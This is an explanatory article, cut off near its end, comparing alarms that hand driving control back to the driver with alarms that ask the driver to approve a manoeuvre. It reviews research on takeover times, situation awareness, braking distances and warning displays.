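# Alarms that hand over control and alarms that ask for approval in automated driving

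## What the two kinds of alarm ask the driver to do

Cars with driving automation can steer, accelerate and brake without help, but only in the conditions their makers designed them for. When such a car meets a situation it cannot handle alone, an alarm alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration in the seat, often in combination. Depending on the alarm's design, the driver must then either take over the driving or decide what the car should do next while the automation keeps driving.

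Suppose an automated car on a two-lane rural road comes up behind a stopped delivery van that fills its lane. Passing the van means crossing into the oncoming lane, which the van hides from the car's sensors. The car slows down. Its software can plan a path round the van and could steer along it, but it cannot confirm that the road beyond is clear.

With a direct-response alarm, a tone sounds and a message tells the driver to take over. The driver looks up, puts down the phone or book, takes the wheel and finds the pedals, and the automation stops steering. The driver then has to work out what is wrong, look for oncoming traffic and choose between waiting behind the van and passing it. If the road is clear, the driver pulls out, passes the van, returns to the lane and can switch the automation back on.

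With an indirect-response alarm, the same tone sounds, but the display shows a proposal to overtake the van, with one button to approve and one to refuse. Meanwhile, the automation keeps the car behind the van, stopping if necessary. The driver looks up, leans across to see past the van and checks the road. If the driver approves, the car signals, pulls out, passes the van and returns to its lane by itself. If the driver refuses, the car stays behind the van. The driver doesn't touch the wheel or the pedals in either case. A driver who can't see further than the sensors should refuse.

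The driver answers a direct-response alarm by steering, braking or accelerating, because control returns to the driver. The driver answers an indirect-response alarm by approving or refusing an action, which the automation then carries out or drops. Most driving studies call the direct-response alarm a takeover request and discuss the indirect-response alarm as manoeuvre approval or driver-vehicle cooperation. *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study of overtaking slow motorway traffic, uses another pair of terms. Its "request to intervene" is for hazardous moments, such as an imminent collision or a system limit. Its "request to engage" is for milder changes in traffic and does not oblige the driver to resume control. The second term is broader than manoeuvre approval because it also covers suggestions that the driver overtake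 manually.

Asking for approval only works if the car can still carry out what it proposes. In the van case it can, because it lacks a piece of information but can still steer. Often the car lacks more than information. If its sensors fail outright, for example, an approve button is useless. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* that when a car reaches the limits of its functions and issues a takeover request, the system can no longer act safely, though it may still help the driver to decide.

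In *Alarm initiated activities*, an older work on industrial control rooms, Stanton divides an operator's handling of an alarm into six activities: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. A direct-response alarm leaves all six to the driver. An indirect-response alarm gives "correct" to the machine, and leaves the driver to analyse the situation beforehand and, ideally, to monitor the result. The word "accept" can be confusing here, because accepting an alarm in a control room only acknowledges that it has sounded, while pressing the button in a car that asks for approval makes the car change lanes.

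### Levels 2 and 3

What a driver must do in response to either alarm depends heavily on what they were doing when it sounded, and so on the car's level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car also monitors the road, within set limits, and the driver must resume control when asked. Until then, the driver may do other things, such as reading, typing or watching a video. *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, by Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter, describes the same arrangement, in which drivers are exempt from driving for long stretches but are expected to take over when the system issues a request.

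A Level 2 driver who follows the rules has therefore seen the van before any alarm sounds. A Level 3 driver may not have looked at the road for ten minutes and has to rebuild situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In practice, Level 2 drivers also look away. The US road-safety agency NHTSA ran one experiment on prompts that redirect a distracted Level 2 driver's attention to the road and another on takeover requests at Level 3. A prompt to watch the road fits neither type of alarm, because the driver responds only by looking.

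Both kinds of alarm can be used at Level 2 (partial automation) or Level 3 (conditional automation), and Muslim and colleagues intended their requests for both. At Level 3, though, a request for approval takes away some of the system's convenience, because a driver who answers it responsibly has to stop reading and look at the road.

### The ten-level scale

SAE's levels describe who drives and who watches over a whole stretch of road. A separate and older scale describes who decides on a single action, and it captures the difference between the two alarms more precisely. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and researchers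 now commonly use it in this form:

| Level | What the automation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
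| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

A bare takeover request is at the bottom of this scale for the manoeuvre, because the driver both chooses and performs it. A request that comes with advice, such as an arrow pointing to the free lane, is at level 4, where Muslim and colleagues place their suggestion to overtake manually. The driver still steers, so this is still a direct-response alarm.

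Indirect-response alarms belong to levels 5 and 6, which differ in what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. At level 5 it stays behind the van until the driver approves passing, while at level 6 it passes unless the driver vetoes the manoeuvre in time. Muslim and colleagues built one system of each kind and gave drivers six seconds to answer in both. They regard level 6 as the border of human-centred design, the last level at which the human holds final authority over the system. In practice, a driver who is asleep or has missed the tone has less authority than the design implies.

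### Reaction time, correctness and mental load

Researchers judge a driver's response to an alarm mainly by its speed, its correctness and the mental load it imposes. All three measures need care, especially speed.

Reaction time is the time from the alarm to a defined first response, but experiments define that response very differently. It can be the first glance at the road or the first hand on the wheel. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, the response is a press of the brake pedal, timed from a stimulus in a detection task rather than from a takeover request. *Automated Driving Systems* (2022), a study of guidance through forces in the steering wheel, measures the time until the driver starts to steer clear of an obstacle. Drivers busy with a visual task took 1.358 seconds on average without the guidance and 1.086 seconds with it. Comparing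 such figures with a time to first glance would mean comparing different parts of the same response.

Lead time, also called the time budget, depends on the situation rather than the driver. *A user study of directional tactile and auditory user interfaces for take-over requests* defines it as the time from the request to the impact that would follow if the driver did nothing, and gives a stranded vehicle as an example. A request for approval may have a time limit unrelated to any impact. If the car can wait safely behind a van, it faces no collision, and the designer decides how long the request stays on the display.

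A correct response is the action the situation called for, as the experimenters defined it before the trial. In a takeover study by Eriksson and colleagues, a simulated car drove at 110 km/h towards a vehicle doing 58 km/h and issued a takeover request 12 seconds before a collision. In some trials a group of faster cars in the left lane was about 165 metres behind, which left room to change lanes; in others it was about 50 metres behind, and the driver had to brake. Displays that marked the free lane or pointed out the manoeuvre improved drivers' decisions but did not significantly change their initial reaction.

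The correct response to an indirect-response alarm is to approve a safe proposal and refuse an unsafe one. An experiment with only safe proposals therefore cannot distinguish a careful driver from one who approves everything. Accuracy scores also do not always measure the choice of action. In the study of automation trust, any brake press within 2.1 seconds counted as correct, so the score measured how promptly drivers braked.

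Mental load is the share of a person's limited attention and reasoning capacity that a task takes up. Researchers most often measure it by asking people about it. On one questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure after doing it, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes after weighting each by how much it mattered to the person. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues, which drew on this index and the Rating Scale Mental Effort and put the mental load of automated driving at about half that of manual driving.

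An average rating can hide opposing changes in its components. De Winter and Stanton report that automation lowered drivers' ratings of physical demand and effort, but that drivers found automated speed control more frustrating than manual control. A rating given at the end of a drive also covers the quiet minutes, not just the few seconds when the alarm sounded, so it is an imprecise way to compare alarms.

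A secondary task can measure, during the drive itself, how much attention driving takes. It relies on the assumption that people respond more slowly to an extra signal when their main task takes more of their attention. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, a study on real roads, used the standard version, the detection response task of ISO 17488. Drivers wore a small motor on the left upper arm that vibrated every three to five seconds, and they answered by pressing a finger switch against the steering wheel. They responded to roughly 95% or more of the signals, so the hit rate could vary little and response time was the more informative measure.

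A slow response in a stimulus detection task may come from an overloaded driver or a drowsy one. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* explains this with an inverted U, in which performance is best at moderate arousal and falls off on both sides. This ambiguity matters more for automated driving than for most uses of the method, because long spells of supervision followed by a sudden alarm can produce both states within a minute.

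Physiological signals need no answer from the driver. The same on-road study recorded an electrocardiogram, from which researchers derive heart rate and the variation between beats. Other researchers record pupil size or skin conductance. These signals are continuous, but they change with arousal, and pupils also respond to light. Researchers therefore tend to combine them with ratings or a secondary task. They cannot safely infer a low load from a driver's still hands. Stanton describes work by Moray and Rotenberg in which eye movements showed that operators examined a fault many times before they touched a control.

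### Why the raw times do not compare

Drawing on earlier research, Eriksson and colleagues describe four steps in resuming control. The driver shifts their eyes from the non-driving task to the road, scans the scene and decides what to do, moves their hands and feet to the controls, and carries out the action. Approving an overtaking manoeuvre requires the first two of these steps, but the driver then presses a button instead of using the wheel and pedals to steer past an obstacle.

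The physical part matters. Wandtner found that tasks occupying both eyes and hands were particularly harmful to takeovers when they had a heavy manual component, including an object the driver had to put down first. A driver can press an approve button with a phone still in the other hand. Wickens and Kessel, whose experiments Stanton reviews, argued that automation shifts the demands on a person from responding to perceiving and thinking. An approve button does the same on a small scale, mostly by saving the time the driver would spend moving.

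The order of the steps further complicates comparing response times. Drivers can grab the wheel almost automatically, before they have understood the scene, whereas a considered approval comes after the judgement. In an example with invented figures, a driver takes 4 seconds under either alarm to judge that the road behind the van is clear. In the takeover, the driver's hands reach the wheel at 1.5 seconds and steering begins at 4.5. In the approval, the driver presses the button at 4.3 seconds and the car begins to pull out at 5. Although the judgement takes the same time under both alarms, taking over looks 2.8 seconds faster than approving if the button press is compared with hands on the wheel, and 0.2 seconds slower if it is compared with the first steering movement.

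One remedy is to time an event that both designs share. Muslim and colleagues measured the time from when the system detected slow traffic to when the car began to steer towards the next lane, whether a human or the automation was steering. This is useful to a traffic engineer who wants to know when the car leaves its lane, but it combines the driver's decision time with the system's programmed delays. Their level 6 system displayed the traffic situation for 4 seconds and then waited another 6 for a veto, so a driver who stayed silent got a lane change after about 10 seconds, however quickly the driver had judged the gap. The times therefore varied less with that system (standard deviation 1.17 seconds) than when drivers received no request and chose when to overtake by hand (8.36 seconds). To measure the decision time alone, an experimenter also has to record the button press and where the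 driver looked before it.

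## How quickly drivers take control after an alarm

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines that start as the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify this input by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal position beyond 10%. Drivers in experiments take about three seconds on average, but the average is below one second in some experiments, and individual drivers have taken more than 25 seconds when nothing was urgent.

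### The steps of a takeover

A driver reading on a phone has to notice the alarm, then go through the steps described earlier, from looking up to steering or braking. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups these steps into four phases: perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The steps can overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still searching the road, so adding up the duration of each step would overstate the total time.

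Instruments can time only some of the steps. An eye tracker records when the driver looks away from the phone and when their gaze reaches the road, and sensors record when their hands are on the wheel and when they make the first control input. No instrument detects when the driver has understood the scene or decided what to do. Most researchers report the total time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed this total across 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*.

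Comparing conditions still gives a rough idea of how long individual steps take. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. This is roughly a minimum, because the drivers had to notice a signal and move a foot but had almost nothing to work out. In studies that compared two conditions directly, a task that occupied the eyes but left the hands free added 0.29 seconds to the mean takeover time. Surrounding traffic, which gives the driver more to assess, added 0.49 seconds, closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and holding a device added 1.33 seconds.

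These differences suggest that freeing the hands often adds more time than looking up, although they compare whole takeovers and don't measure how long a glance or a decision lasts. Another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe supports this. Drivers needed more time to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and process the signal, especially when their arms had far to go.

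How quickly drivers get their hands on the wheel depends more on what they are holding than on what is happening on the road. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to be physically ready to steer or brake hardly changed between takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues measure the time to the first conscious input rather than to the first touch of the wheel.

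### Where the 2.72 seconds comes from

The often-quoted mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds comes from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. They averaged 520 results from studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Each result is the mean for a group of drivers under one condition or, in ten studies, a median that they scaled up to approximate a mean. A group of 20 drivers counts as much in the average as a group of over 100. The results range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

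That standard deviation measures how much the group means vary, so it doesn't show that most drivers respond within 1.45 seconds of the average. Liang and colleagues make this misreading more likely by describing the 520 results as takeover cases.

Individual drivers can differ much more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied planned, non-urgent takeovers by having 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the system until it prompted them to resume control. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). Takeover times are typically distributed this way, with most drivers near the fast end and a long tail of slow ones.

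The slowest takeovers matter most for safety. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of slides on the meta-analysis, describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Conditions with longer mean takeover times also tend to have more variation among drivers, so the mean gives some information about the slowest takeovers. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation is strong (r = 0.82).

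The mean underestimates takeover times in everyday driving for two reasons. Researchers generally left out drivers who never responded, since those drivers had no takeover time to average. Most drivers also had practice, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. In studies that compared first and second takeovers, drivers were about one second faster the second time. An owner who gets a takeover alarm twice a year would respond more like a first-time participant.

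Simulators may have the opposite effect and lengthen takeover times. All but five of the 129 studies used one, and a driver who knows that a crash can't hurt may not hurry. Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72 seconds with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and averaged 1.14. They attribute the difference to the use of real cars rather than simulators. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two groups of drivers may also have been doing different things when they had to take over.

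### What makes drivers faster or slower

Lead time has one of the largest effects on takeover time. In studies that compared a long lead time with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds for a 3-second lead time, 2.05 for 4 seconds, 2.69 for 6 seconds and 3.04 for 7 seconds.

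Motivation is part of the explanation. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. The highest mean in the meta-analysis, 19.79 seconds, comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and it is unlikely to show how fast those drivers could react. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low mean takeover time.

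In one of the two simulator studies in *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), 37 drivers received takeover requests 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation stopped driving. No hazard lay ahead, and some drivers let the whole countdown run out. The researchers therefore also recorded how much of the lead time was left when the driver pressed a red button on the steering wheel. Liang and colleagues call this remainder the takeover buffer. In the figures from Eriksson and Stanton's review, the buffer grows from 1.9 seconds at a lead time of 3 seconds to 4.0 seconds at a lead time of 7 seconds, so drivers used only part of the extra time.

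In their other study, Gomaa and colleagues warned 29 drivers a fixed 7 seconds before a collision, either on the windscreen (a head-up display) or on a tablet beside the wheel. From both studies, they propose longer lead times and head-up displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter lead times and the tablet for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings. The advice for hazardous takeovers needs more testing because neither study varied the lead time before a hazard. The studies also used "complex" differently, to mean dense city traffic in the first and fast rural roads in the second.

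Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In the baseline case, a car at Level 3 or above sounds an alarm in an urgent situation, with 8 seconds or less to a collision. The driver is busy with a visual task but has their hands free, and doesn't need to consider other road users.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
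|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Device in the driver's hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency (8 to 15 s to a collision) | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency (15 s or more, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 s |

In this model, holding a device multiplies takeover time by 1.26, and the presence of other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A driver holding a phone in traffic would therefore take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

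#### Non-driving tasks

In the model, tasks that use only hearing or memory had no significant effect. Wu and colleagues give more weight to complexity. They say that demanding tasks, such as answering questions or recalling earlier items in a sequence, lengthen the takeover, while watching a video has less effect, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree. Many of the demanding tasks they list also require the hands, which may explain part of the difference.

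*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks that drivers did in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h. In one they watched videos and answered questions, and in the other they read news and sent messages. The car asked them to take over when it was 5 seconds from a set point, which was either an exit they had to take or an empty stretch of road. Reaction time was measured until the driver pressed a "takeover" button, so it excludes the steering and braking that followed. Pressing the button is physically similar to approving a request, but here it gives the driver control of the car.

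Neither the task nor the road situation had a significant effect on reaction time. However, both tasks occupied drivers' eyes, and drivers had a task in every condition, so the result doesn't show that tasks are harmless.

Wan and colleagues also recorded drivers' eyes in the 5 seconds before the request. They combined pupil size and the durations of eye movements and fixations into one score, and higher scores went with faster responses. A model that used this score along with the driver's age, gender and experience, the task and the road situation predicted the class of reaction time correctly in 81.8% of test trials, compared with 63.6% for a random forest, a standard alternative. The test set was a fifth of 108 trials, or about 22, so the models differed by roughly four trials, and it is too early to base a car's warning schedule on this result.

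Findings differ on how age affects takeover time. Wu and colleagues report that older drivers generally take longer, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference, and Wan and colleagues found that middle-aged drivers were slowest.

#### Sound, light and vibration

A driver absorbed in a phone may miss a warning light. In the few studies that made the comparison, drivers took control an average of 1.41 seconds sooner when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Researchers agree much less about which combination of signals works best. Wu and colleagues cite one study that favoured sound, light and vibration together and another that favoured sound and light without vibration. A spoken message can explain the problem but takes longer to understand than a tone, which needs a display to provide the explanation.

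Estimates of the benefit of an alarm also vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons, a takeover request shortened the mean response by 0.58 seconds relative to no request, about a fifth of the overall mean. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, reports a reduction of 64.7% and a further effect of 14.8% from head-up displays. Both sources show that alarms shorten the response, but the direct comparisons are more reliable for estimating by how much, because studies without an alarm tend to differ from the rest in other ways, such as using Level 2 cars whose drivers are already watching the road.

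Signals that indicate the hazard's location made almost no difference to the mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, though they may help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

#### Traffic

The two meta-analyses found opposite effects of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer when they have to consider other vehicles, perhaps because they look around before acting. In the analysis of 51 studies, takeover time fell by 10.8% with each increment in traffic volume. The two analyses may be measuring different things, since a driver can be on a busy road without having to fit a manoeuvre between other cars. Dense traffic may also make a driver more alert or more anxious to act. Until a study varies traffic volume separately from the need to fit between other cars, it is safer for designers to assume that traffic slows the takeover.

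### Takeovers without an alarm on real roads

Wang and Zhou studied takeovers in ordinary driving with Level 2 systems, using 16,446 twenty-second recordings from 364 drivers. They excluded takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, and analysed the remaining 6,206. Their results don't test the 2.72-second figure, because drivers often took control without an alarm, and nobody else knows when those drivers first saw a reason to act. In a simulator, the experimenter decides when the alarm sounds and what traffic surrounds the car.

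Wang and Zhou therefore measured time from the moment the system switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started braking or steering before that moment, by a median of 0.08 seconds. This is partly because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off.

Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. In 2,031 takeovers in the study, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. Where drivers braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some decrease is expected because brakes need time to remove a difference in speed, but it means the danger can still be increasing after the driver has "taken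 over" by any of the usual definitions. Half of the closing conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter lasted longer than five seconds.

### The time until driving is steady again

Drivers need time to settle back into driving after they take the wheel. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) analysed 704 requested takeovers from two simulator experiments with a total of 58 drivers. The drivers played a number puzzle on a smartphone while the car drove through a town, and the car sounded a tone 5 seconds before the automation became unavailable. The researchers divided the time after each takeover into short windows and counted a measure as stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one.

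Drivers' eyes settled on the road about 2 seconds after the takeover. Pupil size, which the researchers took as a sign of mental load, settled after about 6 seconds, steering after about 8, and speed after 8 to 10. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had still not settled in the last measurement window, which began at 12 seconds.

These times are measured from the takeover, so the driver's reaction time must be added. With a reaction time of 2.72 seconds, steering would become steady almost 11 seconds after the alarm. Gruden and colleagues argue that the lead time should cover both periods, and the 5 or 6 seconds common in experiments is too short for that. Drivers probably need less time than this to avoid a crash. The takeovers in their experiments included a lane change and a parking manoeuvre, in which even a driver in perfect control would turn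 the wheel a good deal. They also compared each drive only with its own later seconds, which can show that the driving became consistent but not that it was good.

Other ways of measuring give longer times. Gruden and colleagues cite three studies in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another experiment, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover. No single stabilisation time suits every purpose, because drivers' eyes settle quickly while steady steering, steady speed and a sense of control all take much longer than the average reaction.

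### Stopping from 100 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and sounds a takeover request 5 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. The obstacle is then 139 metres away, the distance at which Wan and colleagues triggered their requests. A driver with the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds travels 76 metres before reacting, which leaves 63 metres to stop. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so braking at 6 m/s² takes 27.8² ÷ 12, or 64 metres. The car would therefore hit the obstacle at about 12 km/h.

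A slower driver is much worse off:

| Reaction time | Distance used | Distance left | Outcome when braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 s (baseline of the model above) | 60 m | 79 m | Stops with 15 m to spare |
| 2.72 s (overall mean) | 76 m | 63 m | Hits at 12 km/h |
| 3.25 s (phone in hand, in traffic) | 90 m | 49 m | Hits at 49 km/h |
| 4 s | 111 m | 28 m | Hits at 75 km/h |

Impact speed rises so steeply because a car braking at a constant rate loses half its original speed in the last quarter of its braking distance. From 100 km/h, it is still travelling at about 50 km/h with 16 of the 64 metres to go. To stop in time, the driver who needs 4 seconds would have to brake at almost 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow.

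The example assumes that the car holds its speed until the driver acts, that the brakes reach full force immediately, and that the driver can't steer around the obstacle. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car travels further before it stops. It would need less distance if it slowed down by itself while waiting for the driver, and a free lane alongside could let the driver steer around the obstacle.

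Liang and colleagues want the takeover buffer to be a small positive number, so that drivers have enough time without wasting any. By the same arithmetic, if the driver can only stop, the buffer must be at least the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h. On a slippery road that limits braking to 4 m/s², it rises to 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h. The average buffers of 1.9 seconds with a 3-second lead time and just under 2 seconds with a 4-second lead time would be too short for a stop from 100 km/h on a dry road. At that speed, a driver who needs 4 seconds to react would need a lead time of at least 6.3 seconds, or 175 metres.

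## Whether drivers choose the right manoeuvre after taking control

A fast reaction only helps if the driver then chooses the right manoeuvre. In the stopping example, a driver who reacted in 2.72 seconds had 63 metres left and needed 64 to stop. Changing lanes takes less room. If the car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², first towards the new lane and then back to straighten up, it moves 3.5 metres across in about 1.9 seconds, or 52 metres of travel at 100 km/h, so the driver could steer round the obstacle. If another car is in that lane, however, steering would cause a side-on collision at motorway speed, whereas braking would cause a 12 km/h impact with the obstacle.

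The choice between braking and swerving depends on traffic that the driver hasn't been watching. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the obstacle first because it is straight ahead, but has to check the mirrors for cars behind that rule out a lane change. Some requests call for neither braking nor swerving. If the car hands back control because the lane markings have disappeared, the driver may only need to hold the lane, and braking hard would endanger whoever is following. Wang and Zhou warn that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer, and want takeover times reported alongside measures such as maximum deceleration and time to collision.

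Many takeover experiments can't show whether drivers choose well, because the situation allows only one sensible response. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulated car approached a work zone in the leftmost lane of a motorway, and the driver had to slow down and move right. Drivers also had to press the brake to switch the automation off, so every takeover began with braking. Wang and Zhou's recordings from real roads don't show whether drivers choose well either, because their analysis left out intentional lane changes. To study choice, an experimenter has to vary the traffic so that the right response to the same alarm is sometimes braking and sometimes steering.

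### Displays that help the driver decide

In the takeover study by Eriksson and colleagues described earlier, faster cars coming up on the left either gave the driver room to pass a slow vehicle or were so close that the driver had to brake. They travelled at 150 km/h and took about 15 seconds to draw level from the greater distance and 4.5 seconds from 50 metres back. The 25 drivers, aged 19 to 36, played a game on a tablet while the simulated car drove. Each made four drives of about 12 minutes, with six takeovers per drive.

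Every request began with a vibration in the seat, and on one of the four drives the driver got nothing else. On the other three, the simulator also drew a graphic over the driver's view of the road:

- a blue sphere around the slow vehicle;
- a "carpet", which was a green strip along the left lane when it was free and a red barrier along the lane marking when it wasn't;
- an arrow, which was green and pointed left for a lane change, or red and pointed backwards for braking.

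| Display | Waited when the lane was taken | Changed lanes in time when it was free | Braked although it was free | Median time to brake, lane taken | Median time to change lanes, lane free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 77.3% | 96.0% | 12.0% | 3.56 s | 6.97 s |
| Sphere | 78.7% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 3.14 s | 6.65 s |
| Carpet | 85.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 3.33 s | 5.54 s |
| Arrow | 84.0% | 100% | 6.7% | 3.04 s | 5.54 s |

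Drivers moved into a free lane about 1.4 seconds sooner with the carpet or the arrow than with vibration alone. They did not start steering any sooner; the median time to the first steering movement was 2.0 to 2.4 seconds with every display. The graphics apparently shortened the time drivers spent deciding.

Acting just as quickly would have been a mistake in the other scenario, where the faster cars started 50 metres back. A driver who crossed into the left lane after 5.54 seconds would have done so about a second after the first of those cars drew level.

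The sphere made drivers' choices worse. Drivers who saw it braked unnecessarily in a third of the takeovers with a free lane. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers didn't know what the sphere meant or took it as a sign of danger. It also marked something drivers could already see, while the carpet and the arrow were based on the traffic behind, which is harder to check in a hurry.

When faster cars occupied the lane, drivers braked in 91.7% of takeovers across all four displays but waited for the cars to pass in only 81.3%. So in at least a tenth of these takeovers, the driver braked but still pulled out too early.

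The differences between displays are less certain than they look in the percentages. Each percentage is based on at most 75 takeovers, so the gap between 77.3% and 85.3% is about six takeovers. The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. A driver who stayed behind the slow vehicle when the lane was free counted as wrong, even if nobody was at risk. Eriksson and colleagues defend this by arguing that braking so heavily on a motorway may cause a vehicle behind to run into the car. Pulling out in front of faster traffic is plainly worse, and even with the better displays, whose advice was always right, drivers did so in roughly one takeover in six or seven.

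Drivers' head movements suggest a drawback to giving advice. When the left lane was occupied, drivers shown the arrow faced straight ahead more than drivers given only vibration, about 70 metres after the request. They may have been trusting the arrow instead of checking the left lane, or they may have been looking at the arrow itself, which appeared in the middle of their own lane. Trusting the arrow without checking would be dangerous if it were ever wrong.

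### Signals from the left or right

A driver has to look at an arrow, but can hear a sound or feel a vibration while looking elsewhere. If the signal comes from one side, it might also guide the driver's choice of lane. Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over again*, tested this with 24 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h in the middle of three lanes. The drivers were searching a tablet for the largest circle among many when the car issued a take-over request, about 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. The signal was a pair of beeps, a pair of vibrations in the seat, or both, and it came from the left, the right or both sides. Nobody had told the drivers that the direction might vary.

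The direction of the signal had almost no influence on which side drivers chose. They passed the stationary vehicle on the left in 340 of the 376 takeovers that the researchers could analyse. They did so 92% of the time when the signal came from the left and 90% when it came from the right. Most said afterwards that they hadn't noticed a direction. The experiment took place in Germany, where the law forbids overtaking on the right on motorways, and Petermeijer and colleagues conclude that rules and habits largely determined the side.

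Both neighbouring lanes were empty, so drivers could safely choose either side. The result therefore concerns the alarm's influence on which side they chose, not whether they chose correctly. It still matters for safety, because a driver who habitually goes left needs a much clearer message when the left lane is blocked.

Drivers may choose the wrong manoeuvre partly because a buzz on the right can mean either "steer right" or "avoid something on the right". Petermeijer and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people responded faster towards a signal, and more realistic driving studies in which people who could look at the scene first responded faster away from it. Designers therefore can't count on drivers guessing the intended meaning. Explaining it helps a good deal, but in a later experiment by the same group, drivers who had just received training and instructions still chose the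 wrong side 10 to 20% of the time. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest trying spoken words such as "left" and "right", or a steady force on the steering wheel.

Some drivers in the study by Petermeijer and colleagues braked before changing lanes, and the time they took to change lanes varied much more than among drivers who only steered (standard deviations of 1.57 and 0.58 seconds). The researchers interpret the braking as a way to gain time to resolve the situation. It became less common as the drivers gained experience. A driver who brakes for no apparent reason may therefore still be working out what to do, and slowing down in the meantime is often reasonable if nobody is close behind.

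### Drivers who watched and did nothing

Some drivers choose no manoeuvre at all, even with an obstacle in plain view. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees. Each driver spent half an hour supervising a car, as at Level 2, while it steered itself and kept its distance behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about 3 seconds ahead.

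In the first experiment the car braked automatically, and only one of 30 drivers steered before it did. For the remaining 76 drivers the car did not brake and issued no takeover request for the obstacle. All 76 had received instructions about the car's limits, 16 from a two-page manual and 60 in half an hour of training that covered obstacles the car could not detect. All 76 also got reminders when they looked away from the road for too long, and half of the drivers who had the training got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel as well.

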